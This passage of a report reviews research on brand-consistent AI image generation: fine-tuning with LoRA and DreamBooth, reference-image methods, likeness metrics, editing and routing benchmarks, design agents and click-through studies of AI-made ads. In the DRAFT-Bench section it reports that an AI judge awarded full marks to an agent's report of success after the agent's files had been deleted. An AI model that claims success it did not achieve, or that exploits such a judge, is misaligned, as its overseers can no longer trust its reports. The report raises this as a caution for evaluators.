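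A starts out random and B starts as all zeros, so the correction is zero at first and the model behaves as it did before. After training, an engineer can add BA to W permanently, so that the adapted model runs as fast as the original, or keep the correction in a separate file and swap it for another. Hu and colleagues reduced the saved file for a version of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. They estimated that a hundred adapted versions would need about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes. Separate files suit a platform with many client brands because one base model can serve all of them.

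*Not All Layers Are Created Equal* (2026) describes LoRA as a widely adopted way to teach image models a subject. That paper and Li and Zhu's *Diffu-LoRA* (2026) both drop the assumption that every layer needs the same rank. Li and Zhu give each small component of the correction a gate, a number that training can raise or lower, so that more capacity goes to the layers that need it. They reported that, on Stable Diffusion, their method matched the subject and prompt better overall than the methods they compared it with.

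### DreamBooth

Engineers can use LoRA, which determines which of the model's numbers change, together with DreamBooth, which determines what the training examples look like. Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) designed DreamBooth to teach a model one particular object from three to five photographs without damaging what it had already learned.

Ruiz and colleagues gave all the photographs the same short caption, made up of a rare identifier and an ordinary noun for the type of object. For the flask, this might be "a sks flask". The identifier should have as little existing meaning as possible, so that an old meaning doesn't affect how the product looks. Training would have to undo the meaning of a word like "special". A random string like "xxy5syt00" is not much better, because the software may split it into single letters, which also have strong associations in the model. They therefore searched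 the model's vocabulary for short, rare pieces of text.

The noun connects the new object to what the model has learned about flasks, such as how people hold them and what they look like from behind. Ruiz and colleagues tested this on five subjects, using a similarity score. Generated pictures scored 0.744 with the right noun, 0.454 with a wrong one and 0.303 with none. In their main dataset, real photographs of the same subject scored 0.774. When they called a backpack a "can", some of the generated backpacks were cylindrical.

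But after hundreds of updates on "a sks flask", the word "flask" on its own may start to produce squat green flasks with cork stoppers, a problem Ruiz and colleagues called language drift. They also found that the model could lose variety and repeat the few poses in the photographs.

The prior-preservation term counters both problems. Before training, the original model generates up to about 1,000 pictures of "a flask", and the program mixes them into the training. Ruiz and colleagues wrote their loss for a model that estimates the clean picture. In the noise form used above, it is

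L_DB(θ) = E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖² + λ ‖ε′ − ε_θ(z′_t′, t′, c′)‖² ]

The first part is the ordinary loss on the brand's photographs. In the second, z′_t′ is a noisy version of one of the generic flask pictures, c′ is the caption "a flask", and ε′ and t′ are that picture's own noise and noise level. λ sets the weight of the second part, and Ruiz and colleagues used 1. Under this loss, a model that turns every flask into the brand's flask makes large errors on the generic pictures.

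In a test on 15 subjects, the term reduced the similarity between other objects of the same type and the trained subject from 0.664 to 0.493, and slightly increased variety. It also reduced likeness to the subject itself from 0.712 to 0.684, so a brand that cares only about exactness might leave the term out and accept that other objects of the same type will look more like its own. Training took about 1,000 updates and five minutes on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics card, with the Stable Diffusion of 2022.

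Ruiz and colleagues got the closest likenesses by adjusting all the layers. More recent work often keeps their captions and extra loss term but trains only a LoRA. For example, Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues (2025) did this for a set of DreamBooth subjects in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models*.

### How the failures arise

Overfitting means learning the training pictures themselves instead of what they have in common. When the loss is averaged over only four photographs, the model can reduce it by reproducing them, including the camera angle and the table. Ruiz and colleagues saw this mostly after long training or when the prompt resembled the original setting. Stopping earlier helps, but if training stops too early, the model may not have learned the cork stopper.

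A model can also learn objects along with a style, even if it has not memorised any single picture. Suppose a brand supplies 25 photographs in soft morning light, and 20 of them include the same linen napkin. Predicting the napkin lowers the training loss, just as predicting the light does, so napkins may appear in images whose prompts don't mention them. The surroundings named in a prompt can also change how a learned object looks. In one of Ruiz and colleagues' examples, a backpack changed colour with its surroundings.

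Logos are hard to learn partly because they are small. Stable Diffusion 3 compresses a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to a grid of 128 by 128 cells, then groups the cells two by two into 4,096 patches. If the fern on the flask is 48 pixels square, it takes up about nine patches, or 0.2% of the picture. The loss adds up errors over the whole picture, so even a badly drawn fern could hardly raise the total.

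*FlowFixer* (Jun, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related weakness in a model without any brand training. The researchers, from Amazon and Korea University, added noise to real photographs and had an older Stable Diffusion model remove it in a single step, repeating this ten times per picture with different noise. The results differed mainly in fine detail, while smooth backgrounds stayed nearly the same. A model can fill in most blurred leaves in any of several plausible ways, but it has to reproduce a logo exactly.

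Lettering has the same difficulty. Esser and colleagues reported that Stable Diffusion 3 improved typography, but a correctly spelled word can still be in the wrong font. *LogoDiffuser* (2026) describes generating text in pictures as an unsolved problem and points to the strokes, serifs and curves that a logo has to keep. Its method gives the model the letters as an image, so the model does not have to work out their shapes from a prompt. *SimplePoster* (2026) found that models editing a finished picture frequently distorted, blurred or erased the labels on products.

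Training more weights does not always help. In *CERSA* (2026), which used five or six pictures per subject, both LoRA and full fine-tuning often distorted shapes or failed to keep colours and materials consistent. The comparison relies on example pictures and is meant to promote a new method, so it is weak evidence of how common these errors are.

Another kind of failure appears when a team combines adapters. If a brand's separate models for style, product and font are LoRAs, the simplest way to use two at once is to add both corrections:

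W + s₁B₁A₁ + s₂B₂A₂

where s₁ and s₂ set the strength of each. But each pair was trained without the other. A style adapter that mutes all colours will also mute the flask's green. Raising the strength of the product adapter may restore the green but bring back the studio lighting of the product photographs.

*Dynamic Training-Free Fusion of Subject and Style LoRAs* (2026) says faithfully combining a specific subject with a specific style remains an unsolved problem. It describes two earlier attempts: ZipLoRA, which finds separate mixing proportions for each layer, and B-LoRA, which changes only two layers, one mainly for content and one for style. The paper's own method chooses between the two adapters' results at each layer while the picture forms. It then corrects the picture using two others, one made with each adapter alone.

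The Stable Snacks workflow that Gnibus described avoids this interference by using a custom model only for the style and adding the product with a separate tool.

### Following reference images without training

The alternative is to leave the weights as they are and supply the brand's pictures with every request. The model uses them through attention, the same mechanism by which many image models take in the prompt. *From Noise to Nuance* (2024) explains how it lets text or image features steer the removal of noise. The standard formula is

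Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Q holds a list of numbers for each patch of the new picture. For each patch of the reference image, K holds a list to compare with those in Q, and V holds a list with the information to pass on. The product QKᵀ scores how well each new patch matches each reference patch. Dividing by the square root of d, the length of the lists in Q and K, keeps the scores in a manageable range, and softmax turns them into positive shares that add up to 1. A patch where the stopper is taking shape can then draw mostly on the part of the reference photograph that shows the cork.

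Designs differ in where they put the reference picture. Jun and colleagues describe IP-Adapter as having a separate attention step for the reference, alongside the one for text. Their own system puts the patches of the reference and the new picture in one sequence, so that all the patches can exchange information, and numbers the sources to tell them apart. *Sissi* (2026) describes a simpler method, Diptych Prompting, in which the reference becomes one half of a double picture and an inpainting model fills in the other half.

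The brand doesn't have to train anything, but someone must first train the model to follow reference images. Ideally, the training data would be many pairs of real pictures that show the same object in different scenes, but Jun and colleagues say such pairs are hard to collect. Synthetic pairs are a common substitute, but small details often differ between the two images, so training on them does little to teach a model to copy a label exactly.

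*ProductConsistency* (2026) fine-tunes two open-source editing models on generated pictures of invented products. The team wrote descriptions of about 3,000 products, each with a brand name, a palette, a font and 5 to 12 words on the product. They then ran a text-recognition program on the generated pictures and discarded any with a wrong or missing character. *Decomposing Subject-Driven Image Generation via Intermediate Structural Prediction* (2026) applies a similar filter to rotated views of objects with text. In both cases, the training happens once and the resulting models can be used for any brand.

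Jun and colleagues instead repair the picture after it is generated. Their method, FlowFixer, uses the original product photograph to redraw the product's details. It works on pictures from any model, including Nano Banana, one of the outside models in Brand Studio.

Reference images are probably better suited to products than to a whole visual style. One photograph shows what the flask looks like, but not whether the soft light is part of the brand's style. Thirty photographs can show which features stay the same across the brand's pictures. *Sissi* also reports that combining the content of a prompt with the style of a reference image is still difficult for large models.

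### Data, cost and delay

| | Fine-tuning on the brand | Reference images |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures needed | 3 to 5 for one object in DreamBooth; 10 to 100 in company guides | One or a few per request |
| Cost | Training, captioning and review for each version | No training; more computation per picture |
| Delay | Minutes to hours of computing; weeks with revisions | None before the first picture |
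| New base model | New training, or a partial transfer | The same references still work, but results may change |

Fine-tuning probably costs more in staff time than in computing. RedShark News reported that Adobe charged 500 credits for each model, whereas Stable Socks took a creative director and two researchers weeks of work. That much work makes sense for a product that will appear in hundreds of pictures, but is hard to justify for one that needs only four.

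Reference images add computation every time the model generates a picture. If the reference has as many patches as the new picture and the model processes both in one sequence, attention covers four times as many pairs of patches as it would without the reference.

According to Adobe's *Generate and edit images with custom models*, users can also add a reference image to a custom model to guide the composition.

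### Changing the base model

A LoRA is a correction, BA, to one particular set of weights. If another model's matrices are a different size, BA cannot be added to them. Even if the sizes match, the same position in the matrix may affect different features, so the correction would change the wrong ones.

Farhadzadeh and colleagues at Qualcomm tried to move adapters between related models without retraining. They looked for layers that were similar in both models and converted the adapter's correction to fit them. In one test, they moved adapters for DreamBooth subjects from Stable Diffusion XL to SSD-1B, a smaller model derived from it. The likeness score was 0.352 without an adapter, 0.501 with the converted one and 0.539 with one trained on SSD-1B from scratch, so conversion achieved about 80% of the gain from training a new adapter. *LoRA-X* (2025), an earlier method, restricts the adapter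 during training to make it easier to move. Both methods rely on similarities between the old and new models and need the weights of both.

Companies that sell custom models face this problem whenever they upgrade. Digital Camera World's *Adobe Firefly can now learn and replicate your own personal art style* reported that Adobe built its custom models on Firefly Image Model 4 and planned to adopt Image Model 5. Adobe puts a badge on each custom model to show which version it belongs to. Stability AI promises on its product page that teams will always have "the latest models", but it does not explain whether it retrains Brand ID models to work with them or who pays. The training pictures and corrected captions are worth keeping because customers can reuse them with any base model.

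The problem comes up every time a request is routed, because Stability AI cannot add a brand's adapter to Nano Banana or Seedream, or convert one to fit, without those models' weights. It could train adapters for several open-weight models and let the router choose among those models, but each adapter would need its own rounds of testing.

The platform could also have the Brand ID model generate the scene, then give the finished picture to an outside model as a reference for a later edit, such as adding a headline. This would use the strengths of both, but the outside model might redraw parts that the Brand ID model had got right. If a campaign mixes pictures from the Brand ID model with pictures an outside model made from references, they may also differ in light and colour and lack the consistency the customer paid for.

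## Technical tests of consistency, editing and automated production

Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of Brand Studio. Researchers have tested most of its advertised abilities, but separately and on other software. The most relevant tests are those that include versions of Nano Banana and Seedream, two of the outside models that Brand Studio offers. The results depend heavily on how researchers judge whether an image is correct.

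### Scoring likeness with embeddings

Most tests score likeness with an embedding model, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers so that similar pictures get similar lists. Two common models are CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions, and DINO, which was trained on pictures alone. To compare two pictures, a program scales each list so that the squares of its numbers add up to 1, then multiplies the lists number by number and adds the products. The sum, called the cosine similarity, is 1 for identical lists and near 0 for unrelated ones.

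For n reference photographs r_i and m generated pictures x_j, Li and Zhu give the likeness score as

S = (1/nm) Σ_i Σ_j v(r_i) · v(x_j)

where v(·) is the list for a picture. With CLIP this is the CLIP-I score, and with DINO the DINO score. A third score, CLIP-T, compares each generated picture with its prompt. Li and Zhu warn against reading a likeness score without CLIP-T, because a model can get a high likeness score by reproducing the reference photographs whatever the prompt asks for.

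The background can also distort the result. *Adaptive Subspace Projection for Generative Personalization* (2026) points out that CLIP-I and DINO may give a model higher scores for repeating the surroundings in the training photographs. *Finer-Personalization Rank* (2025) says that both metrics respond more to general shape and colour than to the fine details that identify a subject. A picture of the flask on its usual oak table, but with the wrong fern, could therefore score higher than a picture of it in snow with the right fern.

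Cropping the picture to the product removes the background but does not solve the problem. In one experiment, *ProductConsistency* trained an editing model to maximise the similarity of the cropped product before and after an edit. The DINO score rose from 0.71 to 0.88, the best in the comparison. But the model had learned to reproduce the input picture instead of making the requested edit, and its score for aesthetics and following instructions fell from 8.2 to 5.4 out of 10.

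The formula also compares each new picture only with the references, not with the other new pictures. Two pictures that each score 0.9 against the same photograph can score as little as 0.62 against each other if they differ from it in opposite directions. In a campaign, one flask could be slightly too tall and the next slightly too short.

*LEVI* (Ma, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how often a model gets the essential facts right. It separates a picture's identity, such as the exact letters on a sign, from its appearance, such as the sign's material and lighting, and defines fidelity as the probability that a generated picture has a permitted identity. This is closer to what a brand needs, because a flask can look greener or bluer because of the lighting and still pass, but a fern with a missing leaf fails.

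The best of ten models, a version of OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5, passed 58.7% of 1,375 tasks involving exact text, shapes, counts and layouts. This is weak evidence of how well the models make ordinary advertising pictures. They worked from text alone, with one attempt each, and the researchers chose the tasks partly by how well the models had done on them. Another AI model marked the results, and nobody checked its marks against people's.

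### Vision-language models and people as judges

A vision-language model takes in pictures and text and answers in text, so a researcher can ask it whether two flasks are the same. It can follow detailed instructions, such as the rubric in *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild* (2026), which treats a different logo, a misspelt word or the wrong main colour as a hard error that limits the picture's score to 0.2 out of 1. Blurry small text is acceptable under the rubric if its position and colour are right, though a packaging designer might reject it.

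Such judges miss many errors. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) planted errors in generated pictures, such as a changed colour, a missing object or "COEFEE" on a shop sign, and asked four leading models to score them. When the models scored one picture at a time, they failed to lower the score for 32 to 56% of the damaged pictures, depending on the model and the instructions. When they compared the damaged picture with the undamaged one, they failed to prefer the undamaged one in 18 to 36% of cases.

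In side-by-side comparisons, judges can penalize harmless changes. Khan and colleagues also made harmless edits that still fitted the prompt, and the judges preferred the original in 65 to 89% of cases. Such a judge might mark down the flask because it looks bluer in snow.

Recognising a brand is also easier than checking that it is shown correctly. *From Unlearning to UNBRANDING* (2025) uses a vision-language model to identify which brand from a fixed list a picture conveys, based on logos as well as silhouette and materials. The paper's aim is to remove brands from pictures, but a company could use the same test to look for its own style. A picture might pass on silhouette alone even if its logo is faulty.

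Researchers usually check automatic scores against human judgement, though people also disagree with each other. *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (2025) compared ratings of how well artistic pictures matched their prompts. CLIP's scores correlated with people's at about 0.4, and different people's ratings correlated with each other at about 0.7. Raters judging likeness also need to know the subject, because a stranger may accept a flask with a steel stopper that the company's own staff would reject.

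### Fine-tuning compared with reference images

In *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models*, Ren, Zhang and Xia (2026) compared the two approaches on about 300 people. They trained a separate LoRA for each person on each of three open-weight models (FireRed, FLUX.2 and Ideogram 4). They gave five closed models, including OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana 2 and Seedream 5 Pro, one clear photograph of the person with each image request. A face-recognition program scored the likeness, and vision-language models scored picture quality and how well each picture followed the prompt.

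The LoRAs generally strengthened the likeness, but the results varied more between people and tasks, and the pictures often looked worse. The closed models made better-looking pictures that followed the prompt, but the faces drifted. Mean likeness in new pictures was 0.64 for GPT-Image-2 and 0.50 for Nano Banana 2. When the face took up less than a tenth of the picture's height, likeness fell from about 0.71 to 0.56 for GPT-Image-2 and from about 0.70 to 0.49 for Nano Banana 2. Small logos may also be reproduced less accurately.

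The design of this comparison favours training, because the LoRAs learned from a whole set of photographs while the closed models saw only one, and the program measured likeness against the average of that same set. The two groups also used different base models, so the test cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the model. Ren and colleagues work for Phota Labs, which sells a third method, a stored identity profile that works with several image models. This method scored highest for likeness and came first in about 1,000 paired comparisons of pictures of ten people, judged by those people and others who knew them.

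In *Compressing Image Style Training into a Single Model Forward*, Duan and Chen (2026) found that, for style, LoRA weights had an advantage over feeding in reference images. Their network predicts the LoRA's matrices directly from one or more reference images, instead of the usual practice of training a LoRA for each style. They compared it with eight other methods on 1,000 examples, each with a prompt and four pictures in one style. All the scoring was automatic.

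Two of the three versions matched a description of the style best, scoring about 25.5 against 23.8 for IP-Adapter, the best rival. IP-Adapter also copied objects from the reference pictures, and its images largely failed to follow the prompt, scoring 6.7 for prompt-matching against about 34 for the LoRAs. But the third version, built on another base model, scored only 21.1 for style, below five of the eight rivals, so the choice of base model evidently mattered a great deal. The test examples came from the same collection as the network's training data, which probably raised its scores.

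There is some evidence that training improves likeness and style, but it comes from tests on faces and on predicted LoRAs. Neither paper compared the two methods on a real product with the same base model.

### Product detail and brand colours

The *ProductConsistency* benchmark is closer to advertising. It uses 174 invented products with words on them and five instructions for each, such as placing a bottle on a bathroom shelf. Software then reads the label in each picture and adds up the share of wrong characters in each word, so a score of 1 equals roughly one completely wrong word per picture. The original Nano Banana scored 1.19, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 0.33 and the open-weight Flux.1 Kontext 0.15.

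Fine-tuning on other invented products, with rewards for keeping the product and its text correct, reduced the score of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen-Image-Edit from 1.07 to 0.21. That is a large improvement, although the training rewarded the same measure that the test used. The measure also counts only words that the program detects, so a word that vanishes from the label may not worsen the score.

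A vision-language judge, GPT-5.1, ranked the models differently. It gave Nano Banana 8.8 out of 10 for product consistency, slightly more than Flux.1 Kontext, even though Nano Banana had about eight times as much text error. It rated Flux.1 Kontext higher on lettering.

Newer models do much better on shop pictures, at least according to an AI judge. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CommerceGen-Studio*, collected 400 hard cases from live shopping searches, with thin or transparent parts, tiny trademarks or long text. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, scored how faithfully each result kept the product. In the 200 cases with several input pictures, the scores out of 10 were:

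| Model | Product fidelity |
|---|---|
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 9.41 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 9.39 |
| CommerceGen-Studio | 9.27 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 8.61 |
| FireRed-Image-Edit | 6.63 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 6.05 |

Alibaba was testing its own system, CommerceGen-Studio. The system's image model is less than a third the size of FireRed or Qwen-Image-Edit. Alibaba trained it on millions of product pictures, but it still receives reference images with every request, including a product photograph and a close-up of the trademark.

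An average score can hide serious failures. A score of 9.4 could mean 100 pictures with one small flaw each, or 94 perfect pictures and six useless ones. The second result would be better for a team that checks every picture and worse for one that publishes automatically.

Exact colour is a clearer weakness. Designers specify brand colours with hex codes, six characters that set the amounts of red, green and blue. *Paint-Anything* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 prompts with such codes, for example for a car or a dog beside a chair, and measured the average colour of each object. In the main comparison, which covered only open models, the best standard model, FLUX.2-dev, scored 51.7 out of 100. Fine-tuning on pictures with colour codes in their captions raised a smaller FLUX.2 model's score from 37.0 to 68.6. For recolouring an object in an existing photograph, the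 same training raised the score from 58.9 to 75.6.

Some brands would need a closer colour match than a perfect score guarantees, because the test allows an average error of 16 on each 0–255 colour channel. If the flask's green were (31, 77, 58), a visibly lighter (47, 93, 74) would still get full marks.

Other tests also show that models read colour codes poorly. In *NumColor* (2026), an earlier FLUX model produced a colour from the correct one of 13 broad groups only 13.8% of the time, compared with 7.7% for guessing. An added component for reading colour codes raised this to 55.7%. Colour words have limits too. *GenColorBench* (2025) reports that accuracy was 8 to 20% lower for intermediate colours than for basic ones. A team that needs an exact green would probably do better to correct the colour in ordinary editing software.

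### Whether an edit leaves the rest of the picture alone

The simplest test of an edit, comparing the whole picture before and after, penalises the requested change as much as accidental damage, as *Agent Banana* (2026) notes. The paper instead compares only the background, which it takes to be the pixels that changed less than a certain threshold. This score could leave out a large accidental change, so the paper also checks separately whether other objects stayed the same.

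Deciding in advance where changes are allowed avoids the problem. *Beyond Plausibility* (2026) did this for 1,740 edits to graphics, charts, web pages and slides, and scored out of 100 how well each result matched the original outside the permitted area. Flux.1 Kontext scored 91.6, the 2511 version of Qwen-Image-Edit 87.2, GPT-Image-2 84.5 and an older model, InstructPix2Pix, 39.2. A model that changed nothing would score 100, so the paper scores the edit itself separately. These flat designs are more like a banner or a label than a photograph, where errors may be harder to see.

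*SatEdit* (2026) measured changes outside a mask on only 20 images. Nano Banana 2 altered the surroundings least, and Qwen-Image-Edit altered them more. According to the paper, the test is too small to show how the models would perform in regular use.

A good edit sometimes has to change the background. *CannyEdit* (2025) found that scores for background preservation tended to penalise more natural and complete edits. For example, a flask added to a kitchen counter should cast a shadow, but a pixel comparison counts the shadow as an error. Product insertion therefore needs separate scores for how well the new object matches its reference photograph and how well the background is preserved. *SpotEdit* (2025) provides both, and also includes cases where the model should return the picture unchanged.

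Repeated edits reduce likeness more than a single edit does. In Ren and colleagues' test, likeness fell from about 0.71 to 0.53 with GPT-Image-2 and from 0.65 to 0.50 with Nano Banana 2 over four successive edits, each starting from the previous result. The instructions included turning the person, changing the background and zooming out. The equivalent in Brand Studio would be repeatedly dragging a finished picture into the prompt bar. For the flask, returning to the original photograph or adding the product last would be safer.

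A mask gives stronger protection because software can paste the original pixels back everywhere outside it. None of these papers tested Brand Studio's Precision Inpainting or Product Insertion. A customer can check either tool by overlaying the original and edited images in an image editor and displaying the difference.

### Choosing an image model for each prompt

A router has to predict how well each model will do before any picture exists. *Cost-Aware Routing for Efficient Text-To-Image Generation* (2025) sets the aim as the highest average quality for a given average cost. This leads to a simple rule: for each prompt x, choose the model m with the largest value of

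q_m(x) − λ c_m

Here q_m(x) is the predicted quality, c_m is the cost of one picture, and λ is the amount of quality the user will give up to save one unit of cost. A smaller budget means a larger λ.

Suppose a cheap model costs one credit and has a predicted quality of 0.80, while an expensive one costs four credits and has a predicted quality of 0.90. The router subtracts λ times the cost from the predicted quality and picks the model with the higher result. If λ is 0.02, the results are 0.78 and 0.82, so it picks the expensive model. If λ is 0.05, they are 0.75 and 0.70, so it picks the cheap one.

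The rule takes the quality measure as given. The scores of 0.80 and 0.90 might come from people who rated how attractive the pictures were. Scoring only the spelling on the label might reverse them, and the rule would then choose the cheap model at any λ.

Published rankings of real models differ in this way. Professional annotators for *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026) gave Seedream 4.5 a score of 5.5 out of 10 and Nano Banana Pro 8.6. *PosterReward* (2026), which uses an automatic scoring model for posters, placed both in the top tier. Xu and colleagues' Gemini judge scored the newer Seedream 5.0 Pro above Nano Banana Pro for shop pictures, by 9.6 to 9.2 overall when there were several input pictures. But Nano Banana Pro was clearly ahead in *GenOlympiad* (2026), a set of tasks designed to be at the limit of what models can do. These tests used different tasks as well as different judges, so each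 ranking could be right for its own purpose.

Stability AI's staff score the candidate models in Brand Studio, including the company's own Stable Diffusion. *PosterReward* tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and found a significant gap between most of the open models in its tests and the leading closed ones. For posters, a router that selected models only on quality might therefore rarely choose Stable Diffusion, while one that gave more weight to cost would choose it more often. Stability AI has not published its scores, so customers cannot tell which kind of router Brand Studio uses.

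Rewriting the prompt can matter more than choosing the model. In *GenOlympiad*, GPT-Image-2.5 scored 29.6 on the more lenient of two scales. When the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts first, its score rose to 48.9, above Nano Banana Pro's 40.0 with the original prompts. Rewriting them with a smaller model made almost no difference. Xu and colleagues found that better prompts raised Qwen-Image-Edit's overall score from 4.9 to 8.7 when it edited single pictures. Brand Studio's button for expanding a prompt may therefore affect the results as much as Curated Model Routing does.

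### Agents that plan and carry out design work

*DRAFT-Bench* (Pan and Wang, 2026) is the closest study to a test of Producer Mode, but it tested general-purpose agents. These were OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5. The agents worked on 35 design briefs in 43 variations, including campaigns, packaging, retouching and files for printing. They received scripted feedback from an imaginary client over several rounds.

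Codex finished all 43 jobs. Claude Code finished 35 and exceeded the one-hour limit for a single round in the other eight. The finished jobs in the main set all passed the checks on file structure, but many did not meet the brief. Among the 28 of these jobs that both agents finished, an AI judge found at least one broken requirement in 11 of Codex's and five of Claude Code's. These results don't compare the models fairly because Codex had an image generator, while Claude Code had to make its pictures with code. No professional designer reviewed the work.

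In one case, the brief asked for five packages once the client had chosen a design. The client chose one and asked for a different shade of lime. Codex changed the colour on a sample of two packages and stopped, while Claude Code delivered all five. The agents also had instructions to make only the requested change, so both readings were defensible. A person who saw the plan before the work began could easily have clarified whether to produce all five.

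The study also shows why users should check the picture itself and not only the software's account of it. In earlier tests, researchers deleted an agent's finished files but left its report of success in place. An AI judge still gave full marks, while a judge that saw only the files gave zero. Changing the marking rules also raised the scores of two unchanged pieces of work from 16 and 68 out of 100 to 100 each.

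Software can make some checks without human judgement. *Designer-RSI* (2026) describes an agent that builds designs from stock pictures and typeset text instead of generating every pixel. It checks for overflowing text, covered objects, poor alignment and low contrast as it works. A program can measure these reliably because the position of each element is known. It is harder to check a detail within a picture, such as the fern on a flask. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026), a survey, concludes that automatic checks can reject broken pictures, but that the brand's owner still has to decide whether a campaign is consistent and ready for release.

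Full automation is easier when the job is narrow and repetitive. Alibaba uses CommerceGen-Studio to make millions of pictures a day, all of them main pictures for product listings. A campaign with a new idea and a new layout requires many more decisions.

### How errors build up over several steps

If a banner takes five steps and each independently succeeds 90% of the time, all five will succeed about 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so about four banners in ten will contain an error.

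If the user checks each step, catches every failure and regenerates that step once, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. The chance that all five steps succeed is then 0.99⁵, or about 95%. This is the advantage of approving and regenerating each step separately, as Producer Mode is said to allow.

| How the job runs | All five steps right | Average number of generations |
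|---|---|---|
| No checks | 59% | 5 |
| One check at the end, then one complete rerun if needed | 83% | 7 |
| A check after each step, one retry, all failures caught | 95% | 5.5 |
| The same, but half of the failures missed | 75% | 5.25 |

Checking each step gives better results than one check at the end and needs fewer generations, because the user repeats only the step that failed. A second retry for each step would add less, raising the overall success rate from 95% to about 99.5%. Automated systems also limit retries. The agents in *Mirror in the Model* (2025), which design advertising banners, stop after three revisions of an image.

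The last row of the table shows how much depends on the checker. Khan and colleagues' AI judges missed about a third to a half of the planted errors when they scored pictures one at a time, so a process that relied on such a judge might be closer to 75% than to 95%. Human review can fail too, since a tired person who approves everything catches no errors.

Retries also help only if a second attempt can turn out differently. If the model has never learned the fern, it will probably get it wrong again. If half of each step's failures repeat in this way, the chance of success is about 76% even when the user catches every failure. The remedy for these repeated failures is to change the tool or paste in the real logo.

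Ren and colleagues found that each further edit weakened the likeness. This casts doubt on another assumption in the example, that a step stays right once the user has approved it. Someone who approved the flask in step two should compare it with the product photograph again after step five.

### From the laboratory to a campaign

Most of these tests score one picture at a time, but customers see a campaign as a set. Four pictures can each be acceptable yet show slightly different greens, and the scores above might not reveal that inconsistency.

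The tests also tend to allow one attempt per prompt, which makes the models look worse than they would in practice. If a model draws the fern correctly half the time, four attempts will produce at least one correct fern 94% of the time. But someone has to examine all four, and the benchmarks do not measure the time this takes. They also leave out revisions requested by other people, such as a product manager who changes the stopper a week before the launch or a lawyer who objects to the background.

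The tests also do not measure whether a real client would accept an image. The products in *ProductConsistency* are fictional, and the clients in *DRAFT-Bench* follow a script. A brand's own staff may reject an image that passes every test because it feels wrong for the company, or accept one with a small flaw because a deadline is close. A likeness score also cannot predict whether viewers will notice a wrong detail in an advertisement or whether it will change their opinion of the product.

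## Experiments on how people respond to AI-made advertising images

An image that matches its brand in every detail can still fail to sell the product. Online advertisers usually judge an image by its click-through rate, which is the number of clicks divided by the number of times the advertisement appeared. Researchers have compared the click-through rates of AI-made and human-made images on several live platforms, and have also surveyed people's opinions of them. None of these studies tested Brand Studio, but several used versions of Stable Diffusion.

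### Pictures made wholly by AI

In *The power of generative marketing*, Hartmann, Exner and Domdey (2024) had seven models imitate real marketing pictures, producing 10,320 images, and collected 254,400 survey ratings. Images from the best models were rated higher than the originals on quality, realism and aesthetics. The researchers then gave the same briefs to freelancers and to the models, and 1,575 people judged the results. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 significantly outscored the freelancers on five of ten measures and was slightly ahead on the rest. Its pictures cost 4 cents each, compared with an average of $100 for a freelancer's. But the researchers allowed no revisions, so freelancers couldn't fix mistakes that a real client would have sent back, such as a lime-flavoured drink can designed for a brief that asked for mint.

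Their live test ran on Meta's advertising platform for five days in early 2024. The head of an online marketing school chose a stock photograph of two hands holding puzzle pieces at sunset. Software described the photograph in words, and each of the seven models made one picture from the description. DALL-E 3's picture had a click-through rate of 0.80%, about 50% higher than the photograph's 0.53%.

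That difference comes from 133 clicks against 98, so the true advantage could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 97%. It is also the best result among the seven AI pictures. Four of them did worse than the photograph, and the worst, from Stability AI's SDXL Turbo, had a rate of only 0.40%. The seven AI pictures had a combined rate of 0.525%, almost the same as the 0.522% for the photograph, which ran twice.

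An advertiser can test seven pictures and keep the winner, but showing each picture in this test cost about $50, far more than the $9 price of the stock photograph. 121WATT supported the live test with money and expertise, according to its *Zusammenfassung* (2024), a German summary of the research.

In *AI in disguise*, Exner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025) found the same average result in a much larger dataset. They worked with Taboola, which places advertisements on news sites such as USA Today. In July 2023 Taboola gave its English-language advertisers a free tool that made pictures with Stable Diffusion 2. Advertisers chose when to use it, so a simple comparison could have confused the picture's effect with the campaign's. The researchers therefore compared advertisements with and without AI pictures only when the same advertiser had started them on the same day for the same campaign.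 This left 4,633 advertisements from 202 advertisers.

Across the whole sample, the AI pictures had a click-through rate of 0.76% and the human ones 0.65%. Within the matched groups, this advantage disappeared, presumably because AI pictures were more common in campaigns that attracted many clicks anyway. The estimates are compatible with AI pictures getting anywhere from about 13% fewer clicks to 6% more. In campaigns aimed at purchases, AI pictures also had no significant effect on the share of clicks that led to a purchase. Smaller and less experienced advertisers benefited more than large ones.

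Remi Daviet of INSEAD and Yohei Nishimura of the University of Wisconsin–Madison got a more favourable result in a live Instagram campaign for an outdoor-activities company. *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence to Create Visual Content in Digital Advertising*, their paper, treats finding a picture that performs well and making sure it suits the brand as separate problems. They combined an image generator with predictive models to deal with both. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026), a press release from the journal's publisher, gives an average rate of 0.98% for their pictures and 0.65% for a professional designer's. AI pictures optimised only for their looks reached 0.78%. More than half of the gain over the designer therefore seems to have come from searching for effective pictures rather than from using AI as such.

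Eighteen months later, in a busy booking season, the same system reached 3.38%, against 3.24% for the company's current human-designed campaign. Its advantage had shrunk from about 50% to 4%. The AI pictures were also backgrounds promoting nature exploration. A forest doesn't have to be exact to suit a brand, but the model can get the fern on the flask wrong.

### Human pictures altered by AI

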